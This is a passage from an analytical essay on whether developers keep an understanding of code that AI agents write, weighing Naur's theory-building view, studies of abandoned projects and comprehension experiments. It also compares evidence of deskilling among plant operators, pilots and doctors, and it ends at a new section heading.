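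Storey expects AI to reduce technical debt, because agents can tidy code and write tests, while the other two kinds grow. Storey argues that cognitive debt will grow because people learn less about code they haven't written. Practitioners in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* say this debt can build up unnoticed while the code works and the tests pass. Storey's prediction is plausible, but Storey supports it only with an argument and one class of students, and doesn't compare the student team with one that worked without AI. Storey accepts that developers struggled to understand their systems long before AI, but thinks the gap in understanding can now grow faster and is harder to see.

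Intent debt may be the hardest of the three debts to fix later, because a reason that nobody wrote down can be impossible to recover. Storey notes that some practitioners disagree and think it doesn't matter how a program came to be the way it is, because a team can reconstruct whatever it needs to know.

### Whether a dead program can be revived

Naur took the opposite view from those practitioners. He wrote that re-establishing a program's theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible". He thought this situation would rarely arise, though, because a company would hardly give a program to people who knew nothing of the original team's theory. He expected any attempt at revival to be costly at best, and warned that the new theory might not match the code, so he preferred to discard the code and let the new team solve the problem from the beginning. He wrote that people who have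 to fit a theory to somebody else's code feel torn between loyalty to the text, including its obscurities, and their own developing ideas.

Sean Goedecke, a software engineer who writes from experience of large companies, calls Naur "dead wrong" about this in his July 2026 post *In defense of not understanding your codebase*. He objects that nobody can rewrite a large system from scratch, because if it has users, it contains thousands of odd cases, too many even for a team that knows it well. He says successful rewrites always divide the old program into small pieces and replace them one at a time. A team therefore has to be able to change the old system before it can replace it.

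Goedecke acknowledges that Naur may have been thinking of smaller programs. GCC, a widely used compiler, had about 100,000 lines in 1987 and more than 14 million in 2015. He can believe that rewriting one or two hundred thousand lines is fairly straightforward, but not one or two million.

Goedecke also says engineers revive abandoned systems all the time. In a company with thousands of engineers and hundreds of millions of lines of code, a few resignations at the wrong moment or a year without maintenance can leave a codebase with nobody who knows it. He has taken over codebases in that state and says he came to understand them well enough to be effective.

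His method is to understand one flow from end to end, then branch out slowly while making careful changes. A flow is the route that one action takes through the program. In the bill splitter, an engineer might follow a £10 bill for three people from the screen where the user enters it, through the division and the rule for the odd penny, to the display of what each person owes. Next they could follow the same bill with a tip, which takes much the same route. Once they think they know what a line does, they can predict the effect of changing it, then make the change and run the app. If the amount someone owes changes when the engineer expected it to stay the same, the engineer has found a mistake in their theory and has a good idea where it is.

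Other experienced engineers share Goedecke's confidence. In *Computers can be understood*, Nelson Elhage argues that determined people can answer almost any question about a software system by reading the code, consulting documentation and running experiments. He claims that a person can understand any one layer of a system as deeply as a task demands, not that anyone can know every detail. He also admits that this can take a lot of time. He once set out to build a small web service on an Amazon product he had never used, which he thinks he could have done by trial and error in about half an hour. Because he insisted on understanding each component, he ended up with 30 pages of documentation open and no working service. His examples are mostly about finding out what a system does, which an engineer can confirm by running it. They give less reason to think that an engineer can find out why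 somebody designed it that way.

Sumner replaced more than half a million lines of Bun at once, an exception to Goedecke's rule that successful rewrites proceed in pieces. But the agents translated the old code, including much of its handling of odd cases, instead of solving the problem from the beginning, as Naur recommended. Storey suggests a small-scale exercise closer to Naur's advice, in which a team asks an agent to rebuild one feature with different tests or a new design so that people can recover their understanding of it.

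Jani Hartikainen, another programmer, defended Naur in an August blog post, CodeUtopia's *In defense of understanding the theory of the program* (2026). He accepts that people can work out a codebase they have never seen, but says they end up with a mental model of how the program works, while the original theory includes the thinking that led to the code, which nobody can read off the code itself. On this reading, Naur never meant that a new team couldn't learn an old program. Hartikainen had proposed a similar reading a few weeks earlier, in CodeUtopia's *Reading The Concept of Mind from a Software Engineering perspective* (2026), where he called it speculation.

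Hartikainen's defence of rewriting is less convincing. He doesn't think anyone could deny that rewriting a program from scratch would improve its quality but, as Goedecke points out, a new version can mishandle thousands of odd cases that the old one handled correctly. Hartikainen is more convincing when he concedes that full rewrites are often impractical and suggests applying Naur's advice to single components, where a team might be able to list all the odd cases.

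Goedecke later added a note recommending Hartikainen's post, in which he disputes only a separate point about whether a business can trade understanding off against other values. The best source for his view of recovery is a footnote on Ryle. Goedecke reads Ryle as saying that people acquire know-how simply by doing things, so somebody could learn a codebase by puzzling over the code alone. The boy who learns chess without hearing the rules supports this reading, although he has other players to accept or reject his moves. An engineer with an abandoned program has to rely on tests, experiments and complaints from users.

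The two writers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both think that new people can learn an old program and that partial understanding of a large one is normal. Nobody can recover all of a program's "theory" if that means everything the original programmers thought, but a new team can build its own if it means the three abilities that Naur listed. The team can learn from users what the program is for, and it can show that it knows how to change the program by changing it.

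The reasons behind code remain difficult to recover. Suppose the bill splitter rounds every card payment down because one card company rejects a group of payments that adds up to more than the bill. If nobody recorded this, a new team might think the rounding is a mistake, remove it, and learn the reason only when diners complain about rejected payments. For most code, a new team can supply a good enough justification of its own. It gets into trouble when the original reason was a fact about the world that left no trace in the code, the tests or the project's history. Neither Goedecke nor Hartikainen counts how often this happens.

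Goedecke also says that everyone who works on a sufficiently large codebase has an incorrect theory of it. Hartikainen wonders whether such theories are incorrect or only incomplete, and leaves the question open. The difference matters in practice because an engineer who knows that they don't understand the payment code will probably read it or ask someone before changing it, while one who has misunderstood it will go ahead.

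### Projects that lost their main developers

Some numbers on revival come from open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and adapt. In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) studied 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They estimated each project's truck factor, also called the bus factor, which is the smallest number of people whose departure would put the project in serious trouble. They credited people for creating files and for their share of later changes, then looked for the smallest group of main authors who together covered at least half the files. In 57% of the projects, that group was a single person.

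The researchers counted a developer as gone if their last change came at least a year before the project's most recent one. By this measure, 315 projects, or 16%, had lost their whole core group at some point. Of these, 128 (41%) survived because new main developers took over. In 86% of the surviving projects, one new main developer was enough.

Less popular projects are less likely to survive losing their core developers. Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the study with 36,464 projects, many of them much smaller. Almost 90% had lost all their core developers at least once, and only 27% of those attracted a new core developer. The survivors were younger than the other abandoned projects in the smaller sample but older in the larger one, so neither result reliably shows which programs are hard to take over.

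The researchers measured who made changes and did not test what anybody knew, so none of these percentages is a success rate for rebuilding a theory. A project may stay abandoned because its users have found something better, even though any competent programmer could understand the code. A new main developer may also have written a lot of code without understanding what was there before.

The rescuers' background is more relevant to Naur's claim. In 52% of the rescues, all the new main developers had contributed to the project before the old ones left, so they may have learned its theory in the way Naur recommended. In 41%, they were all newcomers. These roughly 52 projects, one in six of those that lost their core group, are the study's best evidence that outsiders can take over a program after its main developers have gone.

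Even so, many of the rescuers probably had more than the text to work from. Avelino and colleagues surveyed 33 developers who had taken over projects. Of the 29 who named something that had helped, 12 mentioned friendly and active owners or members, and one said the existing maintainer's quick replies were the key factor. The developers cited lack of time as an obstacle more often than any difficulty with the code, but the researchers could survey only people who had succeeded. The researchers also caution against applying their results to companies' private code. A company can pay somebody to take over an unpopular program, while an open-source project usually has to wait for a volunteer. Just over half of those surveyed had stepped in because they used the software themselves.

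### A returning author, a new owner and an agent without memory

People who go back to their own program after a year often can't remember why they wrote it as they did. For Ryle, to have a theory is "to have got and not forgotten it", so they no longer have all of their theory of the program. They still have an advantage over a stranger, because they know what problem they were trying to solve and may recognise their own habits in the code. Ryle compares a thinker who is not yet at home in a theory to a farmer who still has to tread a rough path smooth. Returning programmers are in much the same position, except that their path was once smooth and has become overgrown.

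Naur says a program dies when its team breaks up, but this case shows that a team can stay together and still lose its understanding of the program. A company therefore can't tell from a staff list whether somebody still understands a program. It would learn more by asking the program's author to predict what a proposed change will do and then trying the change.

An engineer who inherits a system from others has no memories of it to revive, but rarely starts from nothing. Hartikainen points out that he already knows a lot about how web apps work when he opens an unfamiliar one. The engineer can ask the previous developers to correct their plans, as group B did, or, if those developers have left, follow flows and test predictions, as Goedecke recommends. In time, the engineer may be able to explain the program, defend its design and change it well. That should count as understanding, even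 if some of the reasons they give would surprise the people who wrote the program.

It is likely to be uneven, though. The engineer will know the flows they have followed much better than the rest, and general ability won't make up the difference. Goedecke repeats a story about a very strong engineer at Twitch, the video-streaming company, who floundered over a request for data because they lacked the local knowledge it required.

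The hardest case is a coding agent that can explain any part of a program on request but keeps no memory between sessions. Explaining is only one use of a theory, so a good explanation doesn't prove the agent has one. But agents can also change code, and an agent that makes a change that fits the design and can defend it has done what Naur asked of a programmer, at least for that part of the program and for that session. In the next session, it has to work everything out again from the text. Naur thought nobody could do this from documentation alone.

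Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, rejects Naur's view because agents remember nothing between sessions. He argues that the theory of a program must therefore exist outside their minds, and that most of it is in the code. He sees this as an advantage because anyone can inspect and run code, but not a theory in a programmer's head.

Monperrus also describes how agents find out things that nobody has written down. They write a probe, which is code they run to learn something, and then build what they learned into the program. One agent that needed to handle replies from the messaging service Telegram created a channel, printed the reply and wrote code to extract the new channel's identifier. In the 29,260 records of agents' work that Monperrus studied, about a quarter of the lines of code were probes. This resembles Goedecke's way of learning a system by trying things, but is much faster.

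Part of the disagreement with Naur is about definitions. Monperrus follows the philosopher Karl Popper in counting a true and justified claim in a text as knowledge, whether or not anybody knows it, while Naur is interested in what a person can do. Monperrus concedes that a computer can't execute goals, values or the reasons behind a choice. Programmers can put these in comments, names and documentation, but no test will fail if a comment is wrong or missing.

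Lost reasons are therefore hard for an agent to recover, as they are for a human newcomer. An agent asked why the bill splitter rounds card payments down may find the answer in the project's history. If nobody recorded the reason, the agent can only infer one from the code, and its guess may sound as confident as a documented fact. Asking the agent for its source is a simple way to tell a documented reason from a guess.

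Hartikainen goes further and argues that language models cannot recover the original intention from code, so they cannot make decisions in line with it. He thinks writing guides for them is "somewhat futile". But his argument would apply equally to a human engineer who inherits the code, and he accepts that people manage this all the time. The Bun rewrite also counts against his argument, because Sumner's porting guide and table of lifetimes gave agents enough of the program's theory to translate it, although Sumner was there to correct them when they went wrong.

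An agent's lack of memory probably matters more over hundreds of changes than in any single one. Each session might start from a slightly different idea of the design and produce a change that is reasonable by itself. The compiler in Naur's example lost its structure over about ten years, as programmers who had the program text but not the theory added to it. Agents could do similar damage much sooner, unless good records or a person with a stable view of the design keep their changes consistent.

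The agent's explanations don't give its human colleagues a theory of the program either. Storey warns that if a team has AI write explanations but never works through them, the team will only appear to understand the program, and its cognitive debt will be harder to detect.

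## What developers know about code an agent wrote for them

The argument for generalizing from software to other work begins with the premise that people who hand over a skilled task stop understanding it. Programming is convenient for testing this because researchers can question people about a program they made an hour ago and check their answers against the code. Of five recent experiments, three found that people knew less when AI had written more of the code, and two found no clear difference.

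### How writing and asking build understanding

People who write an app by hand have to find and fix their own mistakes, such as splitting a bill in a way that leaves the restaurant a penny short, and they probably remember what they fixed. An agent can make and fix the same mistake before the app's owner looks at the screen.

Programmers also learn from the people whose code they need to change. In *The Tower Keeps Rising* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher argues that friction used to maintain some of a team's shared understanding. If he wanted to change a colleague's storage code, he usually had to read it and ask questions, and he might also need another team to agree if their service depended on it. This took time, but it showed both sides whether they still knew how the system worked. Sometimes he and a colleague had to work out again why it worked as it did.

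With agents, one developer can add a login system, another can speed up data retrieval and a third can rebuild the database, all without reading the existing code or talking to each other. Each change may be reasonable by itself. In the biblical story of Babel, work stops when the builders lose their common language. Ronacher thinks a software team can lose its shared understanding and keep building, so it gets no immediate warning that anything is wrong.

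He argues from experience and offers no measurements. Friction never guaranteed agreement, since a busy colleague can approve a change without thinking about it, and he accepts that developers who use agents can still talk to each other. The experiments test whether people learn less about code when they write less of it. They can't settle his point about teams, because their participants worked alone.

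### Finding errors in one's own code

In November 2026, Julian Oertel, Jil Klünder and Regina Hebig published an experiment comparing how well people know code they wrote themselves with how well they know code they had AI write. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, 35 students, university staff and professional developers each received three small Java programming tasks. They solved one by hand and one with an AI chat, and only read the description of the third. The researchers then planted errors in each participant's two solutions and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and timed participants as they searched for the errors. Participants didn't know beforehand that they would have to do this. Because everyone worked under all three conditions, differences in ability between participants can't easily explain the results.

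| Code | Errors found | Seconds per error found | Markings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 32.5 | 2.4% |
| Written with AI | 80% | 41.6 | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 | 12.7% |

The times per error are estimates adjusted for differences between tasks and participants. Overall, people checked their own code 20% faster than the AI-written code and found 11% more of the errors. Each solution contained four errors, so roughly one extra error was missed in the AI-written code for every three people. The difference in time per error is only just statistically significant. If there were no real difference, chance would produce one this large about four times in a hundred.

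People knew the AI-written code much better than code they had never seen. Prompting the AI, judging its answers and fitting them into the program evidently taught them something. But some of this advantage may come from knowing the problem better, because they had worked on the AI-assisted task and had only read about the third task.

Memory also explains part of the results. Participants said they had recognised 59% of the errors they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% of those they found in the AI-written code. Remembering exact lines is a small part of what Naur meant by a theory. The test did not measure whether participants knew why the code was designed as it was or how to adapt it to a new purpose.

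The participants took almost 25 minutes on average to write a solution by hand and about 14 and a half with AI, so they saved about ten minutes on writing and lost 30 seconds on checking. This is worthwhile unless one of the missed errors causes serious problems.

The researchers also interviewed participants, and all 33 whose interviews were usable said that they generally understand AI-written code less well than their own. Yet earlier in the session, 18 of them had rated their understanding of their two solutions equally. Ten admitted that they had checked the AI-written code only superficially, and one of them called this "a problem for my future self".

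Each task was tiny, requiring a single method (a named block of code that does one job, such as working out a grade from a percentage). The AI was also weak by current standards. For privacy reasons, Oertel and colleagues ran a fairly small model, Qwen3-32B, on their own equipment and turned off its step-by-step reasoning. In their trials, it failed the grade task on all ten first attempts when given only the description. Participants often had to correct its work, and five said that making mistakes in the first part had helped them find the planted errors. A stronger model would give people less of this practice, which might widen the gap in understanding, though it could also narrow the gap if it wrote code closer to what they expect.

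### Learning a library and building a game

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether developers could learn an unfamiliar tool while AI helped them use it. They recruited 52 mostly junior engineers who knew the Python language but not Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The engineers had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio. One group had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

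Anthropic reports that in its study, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Anthropic suspects that the group without AI learned to debug by making and resolving more mistakes. The company sells coding agents, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

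Participants knew that a quiz would follow, but the researchers also encouraged them to work quickly. The quiz was mostly about how Trio works and much less about the participants' own programs. The results are therefore stronger evidence that AI can hinder learning a skill than that it keeps people from understanding a particular codebase.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) came closer to present-day work with agents. In the study, 54 computer science students built a version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. One group used an agent that edited the files directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so these students had to write or adapt most of the code themselves. Afterwards the students answered questions about their code while seeing only a few extracts of it.

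In one kind of question, students saw two pieces of code that did the same thing and had to pick the one in their program. The chatbot group chose correctly 96% of the time and the agent group 59%, when guessing would give 50%. The agent group was also worse at saying what a piece of their code was for, scoring 63% to the chatbot group's 86%. But the groups scored almost the same, at 74% and 75%, when asked what would happen to the game if a piece of code changed.

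The students then had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did about as well as the other group. Their starting code was better because the agent had met more of the original requirements, and this made up for their weaker understanding of it. Comparing only the finished games would have missed the difference in understanding.

Balepur and colleagues compared two AI tools and had no group working without AI. The game was small, the participants were students, and the agent ran on GPT-4.1, and newer models are better. The students still preferred the agent, although they seem to have judged their own understanding fairly well, since the agent group rated theirs lower than the chatbot group did.

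### Working in an existing codebase

Professional developers spend much of their time changing existing code, and the evidence about that work is less clear. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) gave 15 graduate students an unfamiliar sports web app of 3,818 lines. The students added one feature by hand and then a similar one with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Their code passed an average of 7.2 tests with Copilot, compared with 4.2 by hand, and they finished the first part of the task in half the time. They scored 48% on questions about the codebase after using Copilot and 52% after working by hand, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

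Every student used Copilot second, after spending half an hour in the same app. That experience should have raised their second score, so Copilot may have reduced their understanding, an effect we can't see in the comparison. One student passed nine tests with Copilot but got no points on the questions about what would happen if someone removed certain pieces of code.

In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) used the largest codebase in these experiments, a web shop with 247 files. They asked 21 students to add user registration to it. Some were allowed to use ChatGPT, and the rest only ordinary web resources. Everyone then added a login feature with no outside help. After each task, the students sketched how the parts of the system fitted together and answered questions about the details. Oertel and colleagues summarise the study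 as finding no major difference in comprehension between the groups. Storey, who proposed the idea of cognitive debt in teams, was one of the study's researchers.

Alakmeh and colleagues think the average hides three types of developer. Self-sufficient developers understood, planned and made their own changes. A second type understood the system in outline and wrote their own plan, but relied on AI to carry it out. A third type, which the researchers call AI-steered, worked quickly with AI, struggled without it and understood little. This is plausible, but the researchers defined the types using the same recordings, results and questionnaires they then used to compare them, so some difference in comprehension between the types was almost inevitable.

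Neither experiment is strong evidence that AI leaves understanding intact. Alakmeh's groups had only about ten people each, so more than half the time the experiment would miss a gap as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found.

### Ways of using AI that preserved understanding

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the people who had used AI and sorted most of them into six groups. Anthropic reports the groups' average times and quiz scores.

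| How people used the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 | 35% |
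| Relied on it to find errors and check code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

People in the first three groups did about as well as those who had no AI, or better. Those who let the assistant write code and then questioned it about the result otherwise worked almost exactly like those who delegated everything. They took four and a half minutes longer than the people who delegated everything and scored more than twice as high, but only two people worked this way.

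Reading an AI's answers was not enough to ensure understanding. Qiao and colleagues found that students who understood less spent 24% of their session looking at Copilot's replies, compared with 8% for those who understood more. The students who understood more wrote more code and kept going back to inspect it. They went straight from writing code to inspecting it an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times for the other group.

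In Balepur's experiment, students who copied the requirements into their prompts averaged 65% on the questions about their code. Those who translated a requirement into technical terms, for instance by saying which part of the page should display a message, averaged 74%. Students who inspected and accepted changes file by file scored 78%, compared with 62% for those who let changes through without reviewing them. Even the careful reviewers scored below the chatbot group's average, so review probably doesn't replace everything people learn by writing code.

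People chose these ways of working themselves, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out about Shen and Tamkin's groups. Developers who already understand more may ask better questions and review more carefully. Balepur and colleagues found the same general pattern after accounting for what the students already knew, but the students may still have differed in motivation or patience.

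*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes that found the opposite of Shen and Tamkin's result. Of the 211 participants, those given an AI assistant did better on a later test without it. Most of the gain remained a week later, mainly among those who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Delegation therefore does not always lead to a loss of understanding. The risk seems highest when people hand over the reasoning as well as writing the code, and never come back to it.

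### What working developers report

Professional developers describe similar problems on larger projects. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh and watched 14 more build an application with their own tools. In the survey, 93% agreed that AI had solved a problem for them that they could not explain afterwards. That figure doesn't show how often this happened to each developer or how much of their code it affected. Developers who read AI-written code carefully reported accepting fewer bugs.

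*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, the October 2026 review of blog posts and other informal sources, reports that developers find they can't explain code they have already added to the product and begin to avoid parts of the system they no longer trust. In these accounts, reviewers who used to discuss a change with its author now mostly confirm that generated code works. Work that requires deep knowledge of the system piles up on the few people who still have it, and new employees take longer to settle in because their colleagues can't explain past decisions. According to one source, "a ten-minute fix when someone understood the system" becomes a four-hour investigation when nobody does.

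These reports are useful because they cover teams and real products, which the experiments leave out. However, they come from people who felt strongly enough to write about the subject. Many were responding to a February 2026 post by Storey that popularised the term "cognitive debt", and the number of sources peaked in March. The reviewers excluded posts that only repeated Storey's ideas. They give no figures for how common any problem is.

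### Whether understanding moves up a level

Many developers would say that these tests measure the wrong things. Programmers who use agents don't need to recognise a line of code, just as most programmers have never needed to read the instructions a compiler produces. Programmers who use agents need to know the architecture, meaning the system's main parts, what each does and how they depend on each other. On this view, developers still understand their programs, but at a higher level.

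Some results fit this. Balepur's agent users barely recognised their own code, yet they predicted the effects of changing it as well as the chatbot group did. The researchers suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with agents learn how a website behaves without learning its code. But both groups got about a quarter of the answers wrong, so the questions can't have been trivial. Alakmeh's second type of developer also understood the whole system while leaving the details to AI.

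Developers can also understand code they haven't written if it follows conventions they already know. Latif and colleagues found that developers understood AI-assisted code best when they had written it themselves or it followed conventions their team shared. Seniority made little difference. Better tools might also help. Oertel and colleagues cite a 16-person experiment in which Chou and co-workers displayed an agent's project as a graph, which shifted participants' attention towards the relationships between its parts.

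The most direct support comes from a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, reported in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), about what AI lets them do that they couldn't do before. About 37% described work that had been beyond them, and 12% described new kinds of work, such as building for agents and directing them. The paper describes a favourable path on which developers' judgement improves along with the AI's skill. But the survey asked developers what they had gained, and a developer can take on more ambitious work without understanding the result.

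None of the five experiments found that people who used AI knew more about the larger design than people who didn't. If understanding had moved up a level, they should have known more, or at least no less. Qiao and colleagues saw hints of such a shift in the students who gained most from Copilot, who tended to improve at saying where a change belonged and get worse at predicting its effects, but neither tendency was statistically reliable. In Balepur's experiment, the agent group was worse at explaining what their code was for, which is closer to design than to detail.

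Developers can lose understanding at the higher level too. Willison (2026) experimented with having AI add whole features to his projects without reviewing how it had built them. It worked surprisingly well, but he no longer had a firm idea of what his projects could do. Each new feature became harder to think about, and he lost confidence in deciding what to do next, which a developer who has moved up a level is supposed to do.

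Willison also thinks the details of simple code often don't matter, because a developer can guess how it works and confirm the guess at a glance. A sensible version of the objection therefore lets developers ignore some details, as long as they know which ones are safe to ignore. Compiler users can rely on the compiler to follow the rules of the language, but an agent also has to make decisions the request left open, and these can matter to users even when they take only a line or two of code.

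### Months of work with current agents

In all five experiments, people worked for at most a few hours and answered questions soon afterwards. They used older or weaker AI than professionals use now, on programs far smaller than Bun. None of the researchers followed a team through months of work on a large system with current agents.

Such a study could find a larger gap, because people forget details and agents can add code faster than anyone reads it. It could also find a smaller one, because developers who keep returning to the same system may gradually learn it, whoever writes the code. One of Qiao's students said that understanding a codebase comes "after working with it for a bit".

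*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers the longest period of any of these sources, following 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Users tended to improve more slowly if their practice records more strongly showed a pattern that may indicate reliance on AI. This was not true of users who had been on teams for two elite contests. Contest problems are short puzzles, so the results can't show whether someone would understand a company's codebase.

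The experiments also measured what people knew without AI's help. At work, a developer who has forgotten how something works can ask an agent and may catch up in a few minutes. The greater danger is a fault that the agent can't fix or explains wrongly. Researchers could test this by giving engineers such a fault in code that an agent wrote for them six months earlier, and comparing their repair times with those of engineers who wrote similar code by hand.

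## What happened to skill in other work that machines took over

Factories, power stations and airlines handed skilled work to machines decades before coding agents existed, so there is a longer record of what happened to the people who used to do that work. "Deskilling" can mean that people lose a skill because they stop using it, or that newcomers don't acquire it because a machine does the task. The two require different evidence. Researchers can show that a skill has faded by testing people who once had it, but newcomers have no earlier performance to compare with, and the loss may go unnoticed until the experienced generation retires.

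### Ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how both can happen to the operators of industrial plants. Engineers automate what they can specify in advance, which is often the normal running of the plant. The operator is left with whatever the engineers could not work out how to automate, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

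Running the plant by hand used to prepare people for such failures. An experienced operator can quickly settle a process at a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. An expert who has only watched the controls for years may be a beginner again. Operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so this person faces a harder job than before with less skill.

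Knowledge fades in a similar way. Bainbridge argues that people readily recall only what they use often, and that they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. If they learn the theory in a classroom without practising, they probably won't understand much of it or remember it for long. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but operators who have to take over in an emergency don't have that time.

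Watching a machine do the work doesn't replace practice. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Some operators resisted automation. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, they switched the process back to manual control on night shifts when no manager was there.

Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or training them on a simulator. But a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. She concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because operators so rarely have to step in. A less reliable machine keeps people in practice, much as participants in one of the programming experiments had to correct a weak AI model's work.

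Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, "which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". She drew on other people's experiments and examples from industry, and did not measure how much skill any group of operators had lost. Later researchers tried to measure such losses, first in pilots and more recently in doctors.

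### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, by Casner, Geven and colleagues, studied how long use of automation had affected airline pilots. Sixteen pilots flew routine and non-routine flights, according to Werfelman's *Use It or Lose It* (2015), a Flight Safety Foundation article. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display.

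Hand-flying skill may be less durable than the results from those 16 pilots suggest. *Flying the Needles* (2016), a larger study in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand, concluded that automation does erode fine motor skills. This is closer to what Bainbridge expected, that people would lose the refinements first, meaning how far to move a control and exactly when.

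The mental skills in Casner's study are more relevant to software, because locating an aircraft is more like understanding a program than typing one. Casner's team suggests that pilots may keep these skills if they stay actively engaged in supervising the automation. Inside Science quotes Casner as saying that the problem gets worse as automation gets more capable, because it leaves the pilot further removed.

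In *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, Leonidov (2025) looked at recent cases in which crews lost control of an aircraft, and found that too little experience of manual flying had contributed to several incidents and accidents. Leonidov also says that automation has made flying safer overall. This is possible even though pilots have lost some skill, as long as the automation rarely fails in ways that only a skilled pilot can handle.

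### Doctors who look for polyps with AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for growths called polyps. Some are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. One measure of a doctor's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI software can analyse the camera's video and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

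In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported that experienced doctors in Poland had become worse at finding adenomas without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that the detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% before the doctors began using AI routinely to 22.4% afterwards. That is about 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma in every 1,000 examined.

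The doctors may have stopped searching the screen as widely. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the software helped them. If that became a habit, it could persist when the software was off.

In their observational study in Poland, Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods and had no separate group of doctors who never used AI. Anything else that changed between the periods, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload, could explain part of the fall. Sánchez treats the result as a signal for further research and says it does not establish how large or lasting the loss is.

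Pedersen and colleagues ran the closest thing to a repeat. Between November 2021 and June 2025, 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that doesn't require laboratory tests.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
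|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the improvement among the less experienced doctors while they had AI. Neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Of the 13 doctors, six ended with a lower rate, five with a higher one and two with about the same.

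These results don't directly contradict the Polish ones. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations while still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary and fade some time after doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may never have relied on it, in which case we can learn little from their results about doctors who do.

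The Norwegian trial was also too small to exclude a moderate loss. For the experienced group, the data fit anything from a fall of roughly five percentage points to a rise of about two. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The less experienced group had also gained more than a year of experience since the first phase, which could have hidden some deskilling. Okumura and co-workers, cited by Pedersen and colleagues, found no decline in unaided detection over about three years, but in their study, too, the effect of AI is hard to separate from the effect of experience.

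The colonoscopy studies provide some evidence that skilled people get worse at a task when AI helps them with it, but much less evidence that the loss is general or permanent.

### Better results with AI

A Swedish trial of breast screening, which reported final results in January 2026, could be read as evidence that AI does not harm skill. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram (breast X-ray). The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard reading or reading with AI support.

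Sánchez reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure. It detected 80.5% of the cancers, versus 73.8% under the standard procedure, with no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common, so detecting more cancers did not mean missing others.

This is strong evidence for using AI in screening, but the researchers compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't. They did not test how many cancers radiologists who were used to AI could still find without it. Suppose a radiologist finds 74 of every 100 cancers alone and 80 with AI. A few years later, the same radiologist might find only 65 alone but still 80 with AI, because the software catches the ones they now miss. The trial's results would be the same in either year.

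A fall in unaided skill would matter most when the AI was wrong. Sánchez describes smaller experiments in which readers became much less accurate when the software made an incorrect suggestion or missed a cancer. Those experiments show that people can rely too heavily on AI, but they don't show whether the readers could have done better before they first used it.

The Swedish trial also found that AI reduced the amount of reading by 44%. This frees radiologists for other work, but reading mammograms is also how they practise. If a clinic keeps the same staff, each radiologist reads fewer images. If it employs fewer radiologists, fewer people learn to read mammograms.

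### Newcomers and the experts they learn from

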